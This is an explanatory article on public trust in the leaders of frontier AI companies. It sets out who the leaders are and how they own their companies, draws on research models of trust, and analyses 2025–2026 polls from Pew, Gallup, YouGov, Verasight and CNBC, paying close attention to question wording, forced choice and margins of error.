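# Public trust in the leaders of frontier AI companies, and what explains the distrust

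## Who leads the frontier AI companies, and what do polls mean by trust in them?

Public trust in the leaders of frontier AI companies is ordinary people's willingness to rely on a small group of executives and owners whose decisions about AI they cannot check or control. A frontier AI company is a firm that develops the most capable general AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Pollsters, mostly in the United States, asked about these leaders repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. The meaning of the answers depends on whom a question names and what kind of question it is, and the surveys differ widely in both.

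### The leaders

The same ten or so names recur across the surveys. Only five of the ten people below run a company whose main AI business is building frontier models. The other five sell chips, software or computing power, or invest. The wider term "technology leaders" covers all ten.

| Leader | Company and role | Founder, owner or manager | Frontier developer? | Estimated wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
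| Sam Altman | OpenAI, chief executive | Co-founder, no direct stake | Yes | $3.3 billion (September 2026) |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic, chief executive | Co-founder, one of seven with equal stakes | Yes | $20–24 billion (November 2026) |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Tesla, chief executive | Founder and controlling owner of SpaceX | Yes | $890 billion (December 2026) |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta, chief executive | Co-founder and controlling owner | Yes | $218 billion (December 2026) |
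| Sundar Pichai | Google and its parent Alphabet, chief executive | Hired manager | Yes | Low billions |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft, chief executive | Hired manager | Mainly a cloud supplier and an investor in OpenAI | Low billions |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia, chief executive | Co-founder, minority shareholder | No, makes AI chips | $133 billion (December 2026) |
| Alex Karp | Palantir, chief executive | Co-founder, shares control | No, sells data-analysis software | $15 billion (July 2026) |
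| Peter Thiel | Palantir, chairman; venture investor | Co-founder, shares control | No | Tens of billions |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon, executive chair | Founder, minority shareholder | Mainly a cloud supplier and an investor in Anthropic | $377 billion (December 2026) |

The December figures are Forbes estimates reproduced in InternetUA's *Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026). Altman's figure is a September Forbes estimate that put him $1.1 billion short of a place on the magazine's list of the 400 richest Americans, as reported in Huxiu's *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman身家255亿美元首次进入福布斯美国富豪榜前50* (2026). Karp's figure comes from Fore's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp predicts he will get 20x richer from AI* (2026). The table gives only an order of magnitude for Thiel, Pichai and Nadella.

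Most of these fortunes consist of shares, so the estimates move with the stock market. Estimates of Amodei's fortune rose from $14 billion in October (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*) to about $20 billion at Anthropic's stock-market listing in November (CBS News, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*) and about $24 billion soon afterwards (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic IPO Creates $166 Billion Fortune For Seven Co-Founders*). According to Lichtenberg, the company's filing for the listing showed about 240 million shares for each of the seven founders, who have promised to give most of the money away. Bezos's fortune rose from $224 billion in the March list summarised in Manx Radio's *Latest world's richest people rankings revealed as number of uber wealthy grows* to $377 billion nine months later. Huang lost $44 billion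 in November alone, when Nvidia's shares fell by a quarter.

Altman does not fit the pattern, because he co-founded OpenAI and runs it but owns no direct share of it. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that he explained this arrangement to Vanity Fair in October. Greg Brockman, the company's president, owns a little under 3 per cent of it and is worth about $25.5 billion, nearly eight times as much as Altman.

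Ownership matters to trust because it determines who can remove a leader. Boards can dismiss hired managers such as Pichai and Nadella, and OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, though it took him back within days. Nobody can dismiss Zuckerberg, whose special shares carry a majority of the votes at Meta. Anthropic's seven founders together keep majority voting control, according to the Free Press Journal, which would give Amodei considerable power but not sole control. Pichai runs Google, but its founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, whose fortunes Forbes estimates at $244 billion and $225 billion, hold most of the voting power. A survey question about Pichai therefore doesn't measure trust in the two people who could overrule him.

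### Trust and trustworthiness

In ordinary speech, "trust" can mean anything from liking someone to being used to them. Research on organisations uses the word more strictly, and much of that usage goes back to *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). The paper defines trust as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party", in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control the other. Trust in this sense is a willingness to take a risk, so something must be at stake, but a person can trust without ever going on to take the risk. People who have proof don't need trust, as a lecture text on a University of Cambridge site points out.

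Mayer and his co-authors distinguished trust, which is a state of the person who trusts, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the person being judged. In their model, perceived trustworthiness has three components. Ability is competence in a specific domain, benevolence is the extent to which the truster believes the other person wants to do good to them, and integrity is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable. Trust also depends on the truster's general propensity to trust, which varies from person to person and exists before they know anything about the other party. Whether the truster actually relies on the other person depends on how their trust compares with the risk they see in the situation.

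A person can rate a leader highly on one component of trust and poorly on another. A lorry driver, for example, may see SpaceX land and reuse its rockets and conclude that Elon Musk is as able an industrialist as anyone alive. He may also rate Musk's benevolence low, believing that Musk would automate lorry driving tomorrow without a thought for the drivers. And he may remember that Musk signed a public letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, then launched xAI that summer. Musk's admirers can answer that he had no obligation to pause when nobody else did. But if the driver sees a man who says one thing and does another, he will rate Musk's integrity low too. He could buy a Tesla, with a warranty and safety regulators behind it, and still not want Musk to decide what powerful AI is for. More proof of Musk's ability would not change his mind, because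 his doubts are about Musk's benevolence and integrity.

The same paper distinguishes trust from several things that resemble it, and the distinctions apply well to AI. People can cooperate without trust if an outside authority would punish betrayal, if little is at stake or if they have no alternative. So heavy use of a chatbot is weak evidence that its users trust the person who runs the company. Predictability is not enough for trust either. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees stop bringing it because they can predict his reaction. Similarly, a poll respondent can be quite sure that a technology leader will act in his own interest, and distrust him for that reason.

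Many polls ask about "confidence", which is harder to distinguish from trust. Mayer and colleagues adopted a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. People have confidence when they never consider the alternatives, as when they leave home each morning without a weapon. Trust involves seeing that the other party may let you down and choosing to depend on them anyway. A survey question about "confidence" in technology leaders measures a general expectation about their conduct, which is related to trust in this strict sense but doesn't require respondents to choose to depend on anyone.

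The model also needs to be borrowed with care because Mayer and his colleagues built it for two identifiable parties inside an organisation, such as an employee and a manager. Most citizens have never met Altman or Zuckerberg and know them through news reports and products. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers, too, have written mainly about trust between persons, with a separate literature on groups and institutions. Mayer and his colleagues warned that research goes wrong if it doesn't specify who is trusting whom, because the object of trust then shifts from one level to another. The risk is acute in these polls, since a respondent who reads "Mark Zuckerberg" may be thinking of the man, Instagram, rich people or AI, and the recorded answer doesn't show which.

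Polls can't settle whether distrust is a bad thing, because they record only where people have placed their trust. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk given at a TEDx event at the British Houses of Parliament, the philosopher Onora O'Neill rejects the common aim of raising trust in general. Her example is the clients of Bernard Madoff, the American financier who ran a vast fraud. They trusted him too much, and more trust would have made things worse. She argues that the aim should be "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". By that standard, people can trust a leader too little or too much, and to tell whether they do, one has to examine the leader's conduct and competence.

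Company leaders and the public have different interests in trust. According to *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a Gresham College lecture on trust and audit, people benefit from trusting others only if that trust is well placed, while misplaced trust can be very useful to anyone trying to deceive them. A company gains from public trust in either case, so a campaign to "restore trust" may not help the public unless the company also becomes more trustworthy.

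O'Neill is also sceptical of polls. In *Onora O'Neill*, an interview in Times Higher Education, she attributes much of the supposed crisis of trust to what people tell pollsters rather than to any active refusal to trust. The criticism is partly fair. Distrust is easy to state, and someone who reports no trust in an AI company may still give its software private documents. But people can refuse only if they have an alternative. They can avoid using a chatbot themselves, but they cannot avoid living in a country where employers, banks and governments use one. Stating an opinion may be one of the few ways they can withhold trust when decisions are made on that scale.

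### Four kinds of question

Polls that reporters summarise under the single heading of "trust" in AI leaders ask at least four different things.

| Kind of question | Typical form | What it mainly picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in a group | How much confidence do you have in the leaders of technology companies to act in the public's interest? | Belief in the group's benevolence, and to some degree its integrity |
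| Trust in a named person on AI | How much do you trust this person to make responsible decisions about AI? | The nearest thing to trust in the strict sense, among people who know the name |
| Favourability | Do you have a favourable or an unfavourable opinion of this person? | General liking, including politics and personality |
| Corporate reputation score | Ratings of a company on several qualities, such as products, ethics and growth, combined into one number | A mixture in which good products can offset poor ethics |

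These poll results can't show whether trust has risen or fallen, or whether one leader is more trusted than another, because the questions differ too much. Some ask about a class of people, others about a person or a firm, and they ask for different judgements. A company can earn a high reputation score for its products while most people doubt that its chief executive cares about the public. Someone may also dislike a leader's politics and still think him careful with AI. The answer scales differ too, so a company's score of 70 out of 100 can't be converted into a share of people with "a fair amount" of confidence in a group.

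Comparisons can mislead even within one kind of measure. Pollsters often report net favourability, which is the favourable percentage minus the unfavourable one. A little-known executive with 5 per cent favourable, 15 per cent unfavourable and 80 per cent without an opinion would have a net figure of minus 10. So would a celebrity with 40 per cent favourable and 50 per cent unfavourable, although half the country dislikes the celebrity and only a fifth has any opinion of the executive.

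Poll results also depend on whether the question offers a "don't know" option. Suppose that 20 per cent of a sample view a leader favourably, 30 per cent view him unfavourably, and half have no opinion. A forced-choice question, which offers no "don't know", makes that half pick a side. If they divide in the same proportion as everyone else, the result becomes 40 to 60, and the net figure falls from minus 10 to minus 20 even though nobody has changed their mind. They may well divide differently, since people who have never heard of a leader are likely to answer based on their opinion of billionaires or of AI. Forced choices therefore make public opinion of obscure leaders look firmer than the public's knowledge can support.

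### Samples, margins and sponsors

The quality of a survey depends first on how its respondents were recruited. A probability panel recruits at random, usually from a list of postal addresses, so nearly every adult could be invited. The better panels of this kind lend equipment to people without internet access. An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered to answer questionnaires online, often for small rewards. Opt-in panels are cheaper and faster, and many respectable polls use them, but nobody knows how the volunteers differ from people who would never volunteer.

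Pollsters use weighting to correct for some of the differences between a sample and the population. If people without a university degree make up 60 per cent of adults but only 45 per cent of the sample, each of their answers counts for 60/45, or about 1.33, and each graduate's answer for about 0.73. Weighting only corrects for traits that the pollster measures and whose true share in the population is known. People who spend their spare time on online surveys may be more at ease with technology than others of the same age, education and party, which could affect their answers about AI a good deal.

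The margin of error covers only the chance error that comes from sampling, not other problems such as a badly worded question. For a simple random sample of 1,000 people and a result near 50 per cent, it is about 3 percentage points either way, meaning that 95 of every 100 such samples would give a result within 3 points of the true figure. Halving the margin requires four times as many people. The margin grows to about 6 points for a subgroup of 250, such as the members of one party in a small poll, and weighting usually widens it further. Net favourability has a larger margin than either of its two parts. For the celebrity above, it is nearly 6 points in a sample of 1,000. The calculation assumes random selection, so the margin reported by an opt-in poll depends on the assumption that weighting has made the volunteers resemble everyone else.

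Wording is the main concern with polls commissioned by a campaign, trade group or company that has an interest in the result. The sponsor can choose the questions and order them to encourage the answers it wants, for instance by describing AI's dangers, or its medical uses, just before asking whether people trust those who build it. It can also publish only the answers it likes. A commissioned poll may still be sound, and reputable firms do the fieldwork for many of them, but its figures deserve little weight unless the full questionnaire is public and another pollster with no stake in the result has found something similar.

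## How much confidence does the public have in technology leaders as a group?

About a third of American adults have confidence in technology leaders as a group. The best current figure comes from the Pew Research Center, which surveyed 3,525 members of its probability panel between 16 and 23 November 2026. Pew asked how much confidence they had in several groups to act in the best interests of the public. For the leaders of technology companies, 4 per cent of adults had a great deal of confidence, 29 per cent a fair amount, 45 per cent little and 22 per cent none, according to FingerLakes1.com's *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026).

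Nearly three-quarters of respondents chose one of the two middle answers. The lower of these is probably milder than the word "little" suggests. When Pew Research Center asked the same question about journalists in December 2025, the option was "not too much confidence", which a wary person might choose without being hostile. Many of the 67 per cent who gave negative answers are probably wary in this way. The split is much more lopsided among people with firm opinions. Those with no confidence at all outnumber those with a great deal by more than five to one.

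Most of the other groups in the survey did better.

| Group | Great deal or fair amount of confidence, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| The military | 75% |
| Police officers | 71% |
| Religious leaders | 56% |
| Journalists | 52% |
| Business leaders | 38% |
| Technology company leaders | 33% |
| Elected officials | 32% |

Confidence in journalists rose by 9 points in eleven months, from 43 per cent of adults in the December 2025 survey, which is a reason not to treat any of these figures as fixed. The rise is larger than sampling error would normally produce. Opinion of journalists may have improved, or the other questions in the two surveys may have affected the answers differently. The 33 per cent for technology leaders also comes from a single week, and it could change as much by the next survey.

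### The ranking and the margin of error

Technology leaders and elected officials are in effect tied for the lowest public confidence among the groups Pew asked about, because the one-point difference between them is well inside the margin of error. *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026), the summary that Pew published on 4 December, described confidence in technology leaders as "lower than for other groups we asked about". FingerLakes1.com, working from Pew's full list of responses, put elected officials a point lower. Both statements can be right only if the summary left elected officials out of the comparison.

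The comparison with business leaders needs more care, because nobody in the survey rated both groups. Pew split its sample at random, so 1,754 people rated technology leaders and the other 1,771 rated business leaders. The two halves differ only by chance, so an analyst can treat them as separate polls from the same week.

This design prevents one answer from influencing the other. Someone who has just rated business leaders might rate technology leaders lower to show that he sees a difference, or give both the same rating to be consistent. But the estimates are less precise, because halving a sample multiplies the margin of error by the square root of two. A margin of about 1.8 points for the full sample becomes the 2.6 points that Pew reported for the technology question. The design also can't show how many people have confidence in business leaders but not in technology leaders.

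Confidence in business leaders was 5 points higher, at 38 per cent against 33. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, one needs the margin of error for the difference between the two halves. This is less than the sum of the two margins, because chance errors in separate samples partly cancel out. The half that rated business leaders was almost the same size, so its margin should also be about 2.6 points:

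√(2.6² + 2.6²) ≈ 3.7 points

The 5-point gap is therefore larger than sampling error. If Americans had equal confidence in the two groups, chance would produce a gap this wide in only about one survey in a hundred. Rounding doesn't change the conclusion, since the unrounded percentages must be at least 4 points apart. The size of the gap is much less certain, with a 95 per cent range from about 1 point, which would hardly matter, to about 9.

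### Questions that mention AI

Pew's November question doesn't mention AI. "Technology company leaders" could mean the people who run social networks, phone makers and online shops as well as those who run frontier AI companies. Three days before Pew's fieldwork began, the polling company YouGov, which uses an opt-in panel, asked Americans a narrower question: *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026)

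Pew and YouGov asked about different kinds of trust, as well as different people. Pew specified the public's interest, so its question is mainly about benevolence. YouGov asked about trustworthiness "in general", so respondents had to decide how much weight to give ability, benevolence and integrity. Someone who thinks AI executives are brilliant but selfish would have to give Pew a low answer but could reasonably give YouGov a middling one.

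Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults directly about AI between 17 and 23 February (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that 59 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. A larger share, 67 per cent, had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

By coincidence, 67 per cent also had little or no confidence in technology leaders in November. The lower figure for companies doesn't show that people are harder on the leaders than on the firms, or that confidence fell between February and November. "U.S. companies" includes every bank and hospital chain that uses AI, and acting responsibly is arguably a lower standard than acting in the public's best interests. The 59 per cent also doesn't mean that the other 41 per cent are confident, because the chart in Pew Research Center's *In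 a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) leaves out people who skipped the question or gave some other response.

Most Britons also had a negative opinion of AI firms in YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, though tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. YouGov asked about general opinion of firms rather than confidence in their leaders, so the survey gives no British equivalent of Pew's 33 per cent.

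### Change since 2015

Technology companies' standing with the American public has fallen a long way since 2015, though the evidence comes from several different questions. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies’ impact*, 71 per cent of US adults thought in 2015 that technology companies had a positive effect on the way things were going in the country. By 2019 only 50 per cent thought so, and the share who saw a negative effect had risen from 17 to 33 per cent.

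In 2018, 55 per cent of Americans told Pew that technology companies had too much power and influence. Pew's *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much* (St. Aubin, 2026) found that about seven in ten now think social media companies have too much power in politics. The newer question covers only social media companies and their power in politics, so the difference of about 15 points doesn't measure a rise in concern.

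People could hold such views and still value the products. In another survey from those years, Pew Research Center found that 74 per cent of Americans thought the major technology companies' products and services had done them personally more good than harm, and 63 per cent thought the same about society as a whole.

In 2019, Pew Research Center asked Americans about technology leaders themselves, with separate questions on several of the qualities that make up trustworthiness (*Why Americans Don't Fully Trust Many Who Hold Positions of Power*). Some 83 per cent of adults said that these leaders build products that improve people's lives at least some of the time, and 61 per cent said that they provide fair and accurate information that often. But only 48 per cent said that they care about people at least some of the time, and only 43 per cent that they admit mistakes and take responsibility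 for them. In the terms of Mayer and his colleagues, the public rated the leaders' ability highly but seriously doubted their benevolence and integrity. Technology leaders were already about level with members of Congress on caring about people, where Congress scored 50 per cent, but did far better on admitting mistakes, where Congress scored about 20 per cent.

The difference between the 48 per cent from 2019 and the 33 per cent from 2026 does not establish a decline, because the 2019 question was much easier to answer positively. Anyone who thought that the leaders cared "some of the time" counted towards the 48 per cent. The 2019 study also had a confidence question, but it covered business leaders and elected officials in general, so there is no earlier figure for technology leaders from that study.

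The only consistent series on this question comes from Gallup, which added large technology companies to its annual list of institutions in 2020. Each year Gallup telephones a random sample of adults and asks whether they have "a great deal, quite a lot, some, or very little" confidence in each institution. The table combines the top two answers, from the yearly results in Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026). The last column averages the same figure for the 14 institutions that Gallup has asked about every year since 1993, such as the military, banks, newspapers and Congress.

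| June of | Large technology companies | Big business | Average of 14 institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | 19% | 36% |
| 2021 | 29% | 18% | 33% |
| 2022 | 26% | 14% | 27% |
| 2023 | 26% | 14% | 26% |
| 2024 | 27% | 16% | 28% |
| 2025 | 24% | 15% | 28% |
| 2026 | 20% | 17% | 27% |

The yearly figures for confidence in technology companies look more like two separate falls with a pause between them than the steady fall described in Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*. The first fall, from 2020 to 2022, is weak evidence of a problem specific to these companies, because confidence in American institutions generally jumped at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and then collapsed. The average institution lost 9 points, while technology companies lost 6. After 2022 the average barely moved, but technology companies lost another 6 points, all of them after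 2024. The later fall is therefore better evidence of such a problem.

Gallup's samples are too small to measure slight year-to-year changes reliably. The 2026 poll reached 1,001 adults and had a margin of error of 4 points, so the margin for a difference between two such polls is nearly 6. The 4-point drop in high confidence since 2025 could be chance, and the 6-point drop since 2022 is only just outside the margin. The clearest recent change is in the share of Americans with very little or no confidence in large technology companies, which rose from 32 per cent in 2025 to 41 per cent in 2026. Gallup found no comparable rise for any other institution.

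Most of the gap between Gallup's 20 per cent and Pew's 33 per cent could come from the answer scales. Gallup offers a middle answer, "some" confidence, which 38 per cent chose in 2026 and which doesn't count as confidence in the table. Pew offers no middle answer, so lukewarm respondents have to lean one way or the other. If a third of Gallup's "some" group leaned towards confidence, Gallup's figure would rise to about 33 per cent.

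Technology and business also rank differently in the two polls. In Gallup's poll, large technology companies were 3 points ahead of big business, while in Pew's survey, technology leaders were 5 points behind business leaders. Gallup's 3-point gap may be due to chance. The wording also matters, because "business leaders" can include the owner of a local building firm. In the same Gallup poll, 67 per cent of Americans had confidence in small business and 17 per cent in big business.

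Young adults have the least confidence in technology companies. Gallup found that 56 per cent of people aged 18 to 34 had very little confidence in them, compared with 27 per cent of those aged 55 and over. Young adults are also critical of other institutions, with 62 per cent having very little confidence in big business, compared with 37 per cent of the oldest group. Their opinion of technology companies therefore seems to be part of a wider disillusionment. Men were about twice as likely as women to have confidence in technology companies, at 26 per cent compared with 12 per cent. Education made almost no difference, which suggests that a lack of schooling doesn't explain the distrust.

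### Experts and the public

People who work on AI know more about the companies than most survey respondents do, so their opinions are a useful comparison. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers with papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they would trust various organisations, if in a position to strongly shape advanced AI, to do so in the public's best interests, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). The paper compares the results with a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults.

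The researchers had moderate trust in most Western technology companies. They rated OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind above the other companies on the list. They trusted scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations more than any company, giving them average scores above 2. Both the researchers and the public trusted Facebook, now Meta, less than any other American technology company.

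Researchers and the public disagreed much more about who else might be trusted with AI. Researchers working in the United States gave the American military an average of 0.73, while the public gave it 1.56, one of the public's highest scores. The researchers trusted the United Nations more than the public did, giving it 1.74 compared with the public's 1.06. Expertise seems to be associated more with different views about which public bodies should have power over AI than with special faith in the companies.

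The comparison has several weaknesses. Only 17 per cent of the researchers Zhang and colleagues contacted took part, and they may differ from those who didn't. The researchers came from many countries, while the public sample was American. The two groups answered similar but not identical questions, and these were about organisations, so the answers don't show what the researchers thought of the people in charge. The researchers may also have viewed OpenAI favourably partly because it was founded as a non-profit, and it had begun to move away from that structure only six months before the survey.

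The survey is also old for this subject. The researchers answered it in September and October 2019, before Anthropic and xAI existed and three years before the release of ChatGPT made AI companies familiar to the general public.

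## How do people rate the individual leaders?

Americans give poor ratings to most of the technology leaders named in polls. The leaders' ranking, however, depends a good deal on how the pollster treats people who have never heard of them. Almost every American knows who Elon Musk is, while about half don't know who Dario Amodei is, so a poll that makes everyone rate both men partly measures how well known they are.

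### The CNBC and Generation Lab poll

The most widely reported ratings come from an August 2026 poll by CNBC and Generation Lab, a research company that surveys young people. The pollsters asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine named executives to act responsibly on AI. This question comes close to measuring trust in the strict sense.

For each of the nine leaders, at least 65 per cent of respondents said they didn't trust that leader. In the table, the trust percentages come from TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026). The distrust percentages come from Wilkins's *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (2026) and TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*.

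| Leader | Trust | Don't trust |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | 35% | 65% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 31% | 69% |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | 30% | 70% |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 29% | 71% |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Between 26% and 29% | About 70% |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | 26% | About 75% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 24% | About 75% |
| Peter Thiel, Palantir | 21% | 79% |
| Alex Karp, Palantir | 19% | 81% |

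Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young* puts distrust of Altman at about 75 per cent. That is probably a mistake, since 31 per cent trusted him.

The poll's margin of error of 2.97 points is exactly what the formula for a simple random sample of 1,088 people gives, so it doesn't account for weighting, and the true margin is probably wider. Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg are effectively tied. The 7-point gap between Altman and Amodei is harder to attribute to chance, because the same people rated both men and the margin of error for the gap is less than 5 points.

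These results cover only young adults. Older Americans were less hostile to technology companies in Gallup's poll, so they might well have rated the nine leaders more favorably.

### How the poll treated people with no opinion

The published results include no share for people who didn't know. For each of the six leaders with exact figures for both trust and distrust, the two add up to 100 per cent. The rougher figures for the other leaders are consistent with this. For example, *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (The News International, 2026) says that "more than three in four" respondents distrusted Amodei. This fits the finding that 24 per cent trusted him, which leaves 76 per cent.

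The poll most likely made people choose between "trust" and "don't trust", the only two answers Wilkins mentions. But news reports of the poll don't reproduce the questionnaire, and the percentages would look the same if CNBC had offered a "don't know" option and excluded the people who chose it. In that case, the 24 per cent figure for Amodei would cover only people with an opinion of him, and the result would be more damaging to him.

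When a poll forces people to choose an answer, those who don't know a leader are more likely to say they distrust him than that they dislike him. A nurse who has never heard of Alex Karp, for example, has no basis for saying whether she likes him and might answer either way. But if she is asked whether she trusts him to act responsibly on AI, she can truthfully answer "don't trust" without having judged his character, because few people would rely on a stranger for something important. The results would not distinguish her from someone who has followed Palantir's work for the US immigration authorities for years and thinks Karp is dangerous.

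Young Americans' generally negative mood probably makes such answers more negative, because people in that mood are unlikely to trust an executive they don't know much about. Generation Lab's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, described young Americans as "kind of thumbs-down on everything" in Axios's *Youth poll*, which reports a separate survey of the same age group that ended on 4 August. In that survey, more respondents trusted neither political party to bring down the cost of living than trusted either one.

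### How many people know the leaders

In April 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 2,000 American adults for their opinion of several technology executives, with the option to answer that they were neutral or unfamiliar with the person. *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) reports that the few people with an opinion of Amodei were almost evenly divided. Verasight published the other leaders' results separately, in *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is* (2026) and *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026). The last column of the table excludes people who were neutral or unfamiliar with the leader.

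| Leader | Not familiar | Neutral | Favourable | Unfavourable | Favourable, among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 2% | 16% | 34% | 47% | 42% |
| Altman | 31% | 24% | 18% | 28% | 39% |
| Huang | 45% | 25% | 18% | 12% | 60% |
| Amodei | 50% | 24% | 12% | 13% | 48% |

Among people with an opinion, Huang and Amodei get better ratings than Musk and Altman. In CNBC's poll, Huang and Amodei did worse than the other two, even though Amodei's company, Anthropic, has a good reputation. A forced choice would produce this reversal because it puts lesser-known leaders at a disadvantage.

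The penalty could have halved Amodei's trust rating. If half of CNBC's respondents knew who he was, and 48 per cent of that half trusted him, they would make up 24 per cent of the whole sample, the figure CNBC published. Everyone who had never heard of him would then have answered "don't trust".

The match is partly luck. The same calculation for Musk gives 41 per cent, but only 30 per cent of CNBC's respondents trusted him, and hardly any of that gap can be due to people not knowing who he is. Young people may be harsher than adults in general, or people may be slower to trust a leader with AI than to say they like him. Either would also have lowered Amodei's score among people who knew him. Amodei's obscurity probably explains a good part of his low rating, but to find out how much, a pollster would have to ask the same young people whether they know him and whether they trust him.

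Even Verasight's survey probably overstates how well people know these executives, because it printed the company next to each name. Someone who has never heard of Altman but sees "OpenAI" beside his name may answer with an opinion of ChatGPT. YouGov, which asks whether people have heard of someone, gave Altman a "fame" score of 46 per cent and Musk one of 96 per cent in May 2026. An undated YouGov page, *Sam Altman*, puts Altman's fame at 57 per cent. Both of his scores are well below the 69 per cent of Verasight's respondents who didn't say that they were unfamiliar with him.

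YouGov's "popularity" score is easy to misread. It is the percentage of all adults who like a person, including those who have never heard of him, so an obscure leader can't score highly however much his acquaintances admire him. In May, Altman's popularity was 11 per cent and Musk's 29 per cent. Dividing each figure by the man's fame gives the share who like him among people who have heard of him:

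Altman: 11 / 46 ≈ 24 per cent

Musk: 29 / 96 ≈ 30 per cent

The 18-point gap in popularity shrinks to about 6 points. YouGov's *Sam Altman fame & popularity tracker* uses quarterly samples of 1,125 to 1,547 adults. Only about 500 to 700 people in each sample had heard of Altman, so even the 6-point gap is uncertain.

Some of the companies are better known than their leaders, and others are far less known. In March 2026, three researchers at the California Institute of Technology asked 2,187 registered voters from YouGov's panel which companies on a list they had heard of. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports that 96 per cent had heard of Google and Amazon, 74 per cent of OpenAI, 54 per cent of Nvidia, 47 per cent of Anthropic and 15 per cent of xAI. Only 1.8 per cent claimed to have heard of Moros, a made-up company on the list,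 so most respondents weren't ticking names at random.

The 47 per cent for Anthropic is another sign that Verasight's figures overstate how well known the leaders are. Amodei can hardly be better known than the company he runs, yet only half of Verasight's respondents said they were unfamiliar with him. Some of those who chose the neutral answer had probably never heard of him.

Nearly everyone has an opinion of Musk, but about six in seven voters haven't heard of xAI, the company that makes him a leader in frontier AI. Most people must therefore be rating him for his cars, rockets, social network or politics. Verasight labeled him "Tesla, SpaceX, X" and didn't mention AI.

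Young adults know AI products somewhat better than older adults do. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 59 per cent of people aged 18 to 29 had heard of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, compared with 51 per cent of all adults. The roughly four in ten young adults who hadn't heard of it are unlikely to know who runs Anthropic. Axios reports that only 20 per cent of people aged 18 to 34 had used Claude in the past month, while 61 per cent had used ChatGPT.

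### Ratings among people with an opinion

Net favourability makes little-known leaders look more popular than they are, because people with no opinion count as zero. A poll commissioned by the Tech Oversight Project, an American group that campaigns for tighter control of large technology companies, shows this effect. Public Policy Polling surveyed 541 registered voters for the group by telephone and text message on 3 and 4 June 2025. *Three-quarters of Americans see through tech CEOs’ MAGA posturing*, the group's statement on the results, gave Altman a net favourability of −36 and Zuckerberg one of −59, which makes Altman seem much less unpopular.

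The full results are in Public Policy Polling's *National Survey Results* (2025). Tim Cook was then the chief executive of Apple.

| Leader | Favourable | Unfavourable | Not sure | Net | Favourable, among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 31% | 44% | 25% | −14 | 41% |
| Bezos | 22% | 67% | 12% | −45 | 25% |
| Pichai | 17% | 55% | 28% | −38 | 24% |
| Altman | 14% | 50% | 36% | −36 | 22% |
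| Zuckerberg | 15% | 74% | 13% | −59 | 17% |

The last column divides the favourable percentage by the total of favourable and unfavourable answers:

Altman: 14 / (14 + 50) = 14 / 64 ≈ 22 per cent

Zuckerberg: 15 / (15 + 74) = 15 / 89 ≈ 17 per cent

Altman's net score was better mainly because more than a third of voters weren't sure what they thought of him. Most of his advantage disappears when undecided voters are excluded. Only about 350 people in the sample had an opinion of him, so the remaining 5 points could be due to chance. Bezos has a worse net score than Altman but a slightly higher share of favourable opinions.

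If those voters came to judge Altman as the others did, 22 per cent of all voters would view him favourably and 78 per cent unfavourably. His net score would fall from −36 to −56 even if no one changed an existing opinion. This calculation may not predict the outcome, since people who learn about a leader late may differ from those who already have an opinion.

Pichai's ratings are a partial test of whether people tend to dislike a leader once they learn who he is. Public Policy Polling's *National Survey Results* (2024) reports the same pollster's answers to the same question from 568 registered voters in March 2024. It found that 36 per cent weren't sure about him, 44 per cent viewed him unfavourably and 18 per cent favourably. By June 2025 the "not sure" group had shrunk by 8 points and the unfavourable group had grown by 11, while the favourable group had barely changed. We would expect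 this if most people who had just learned who Pichai was disliked him. But opinion of Zuckerberg and Bezos, whom most people already knew of, also worsened by 8 or 9 points over the same period. At least part of the change in Pichai's rating was therefore probably a general turn against technology leaders.

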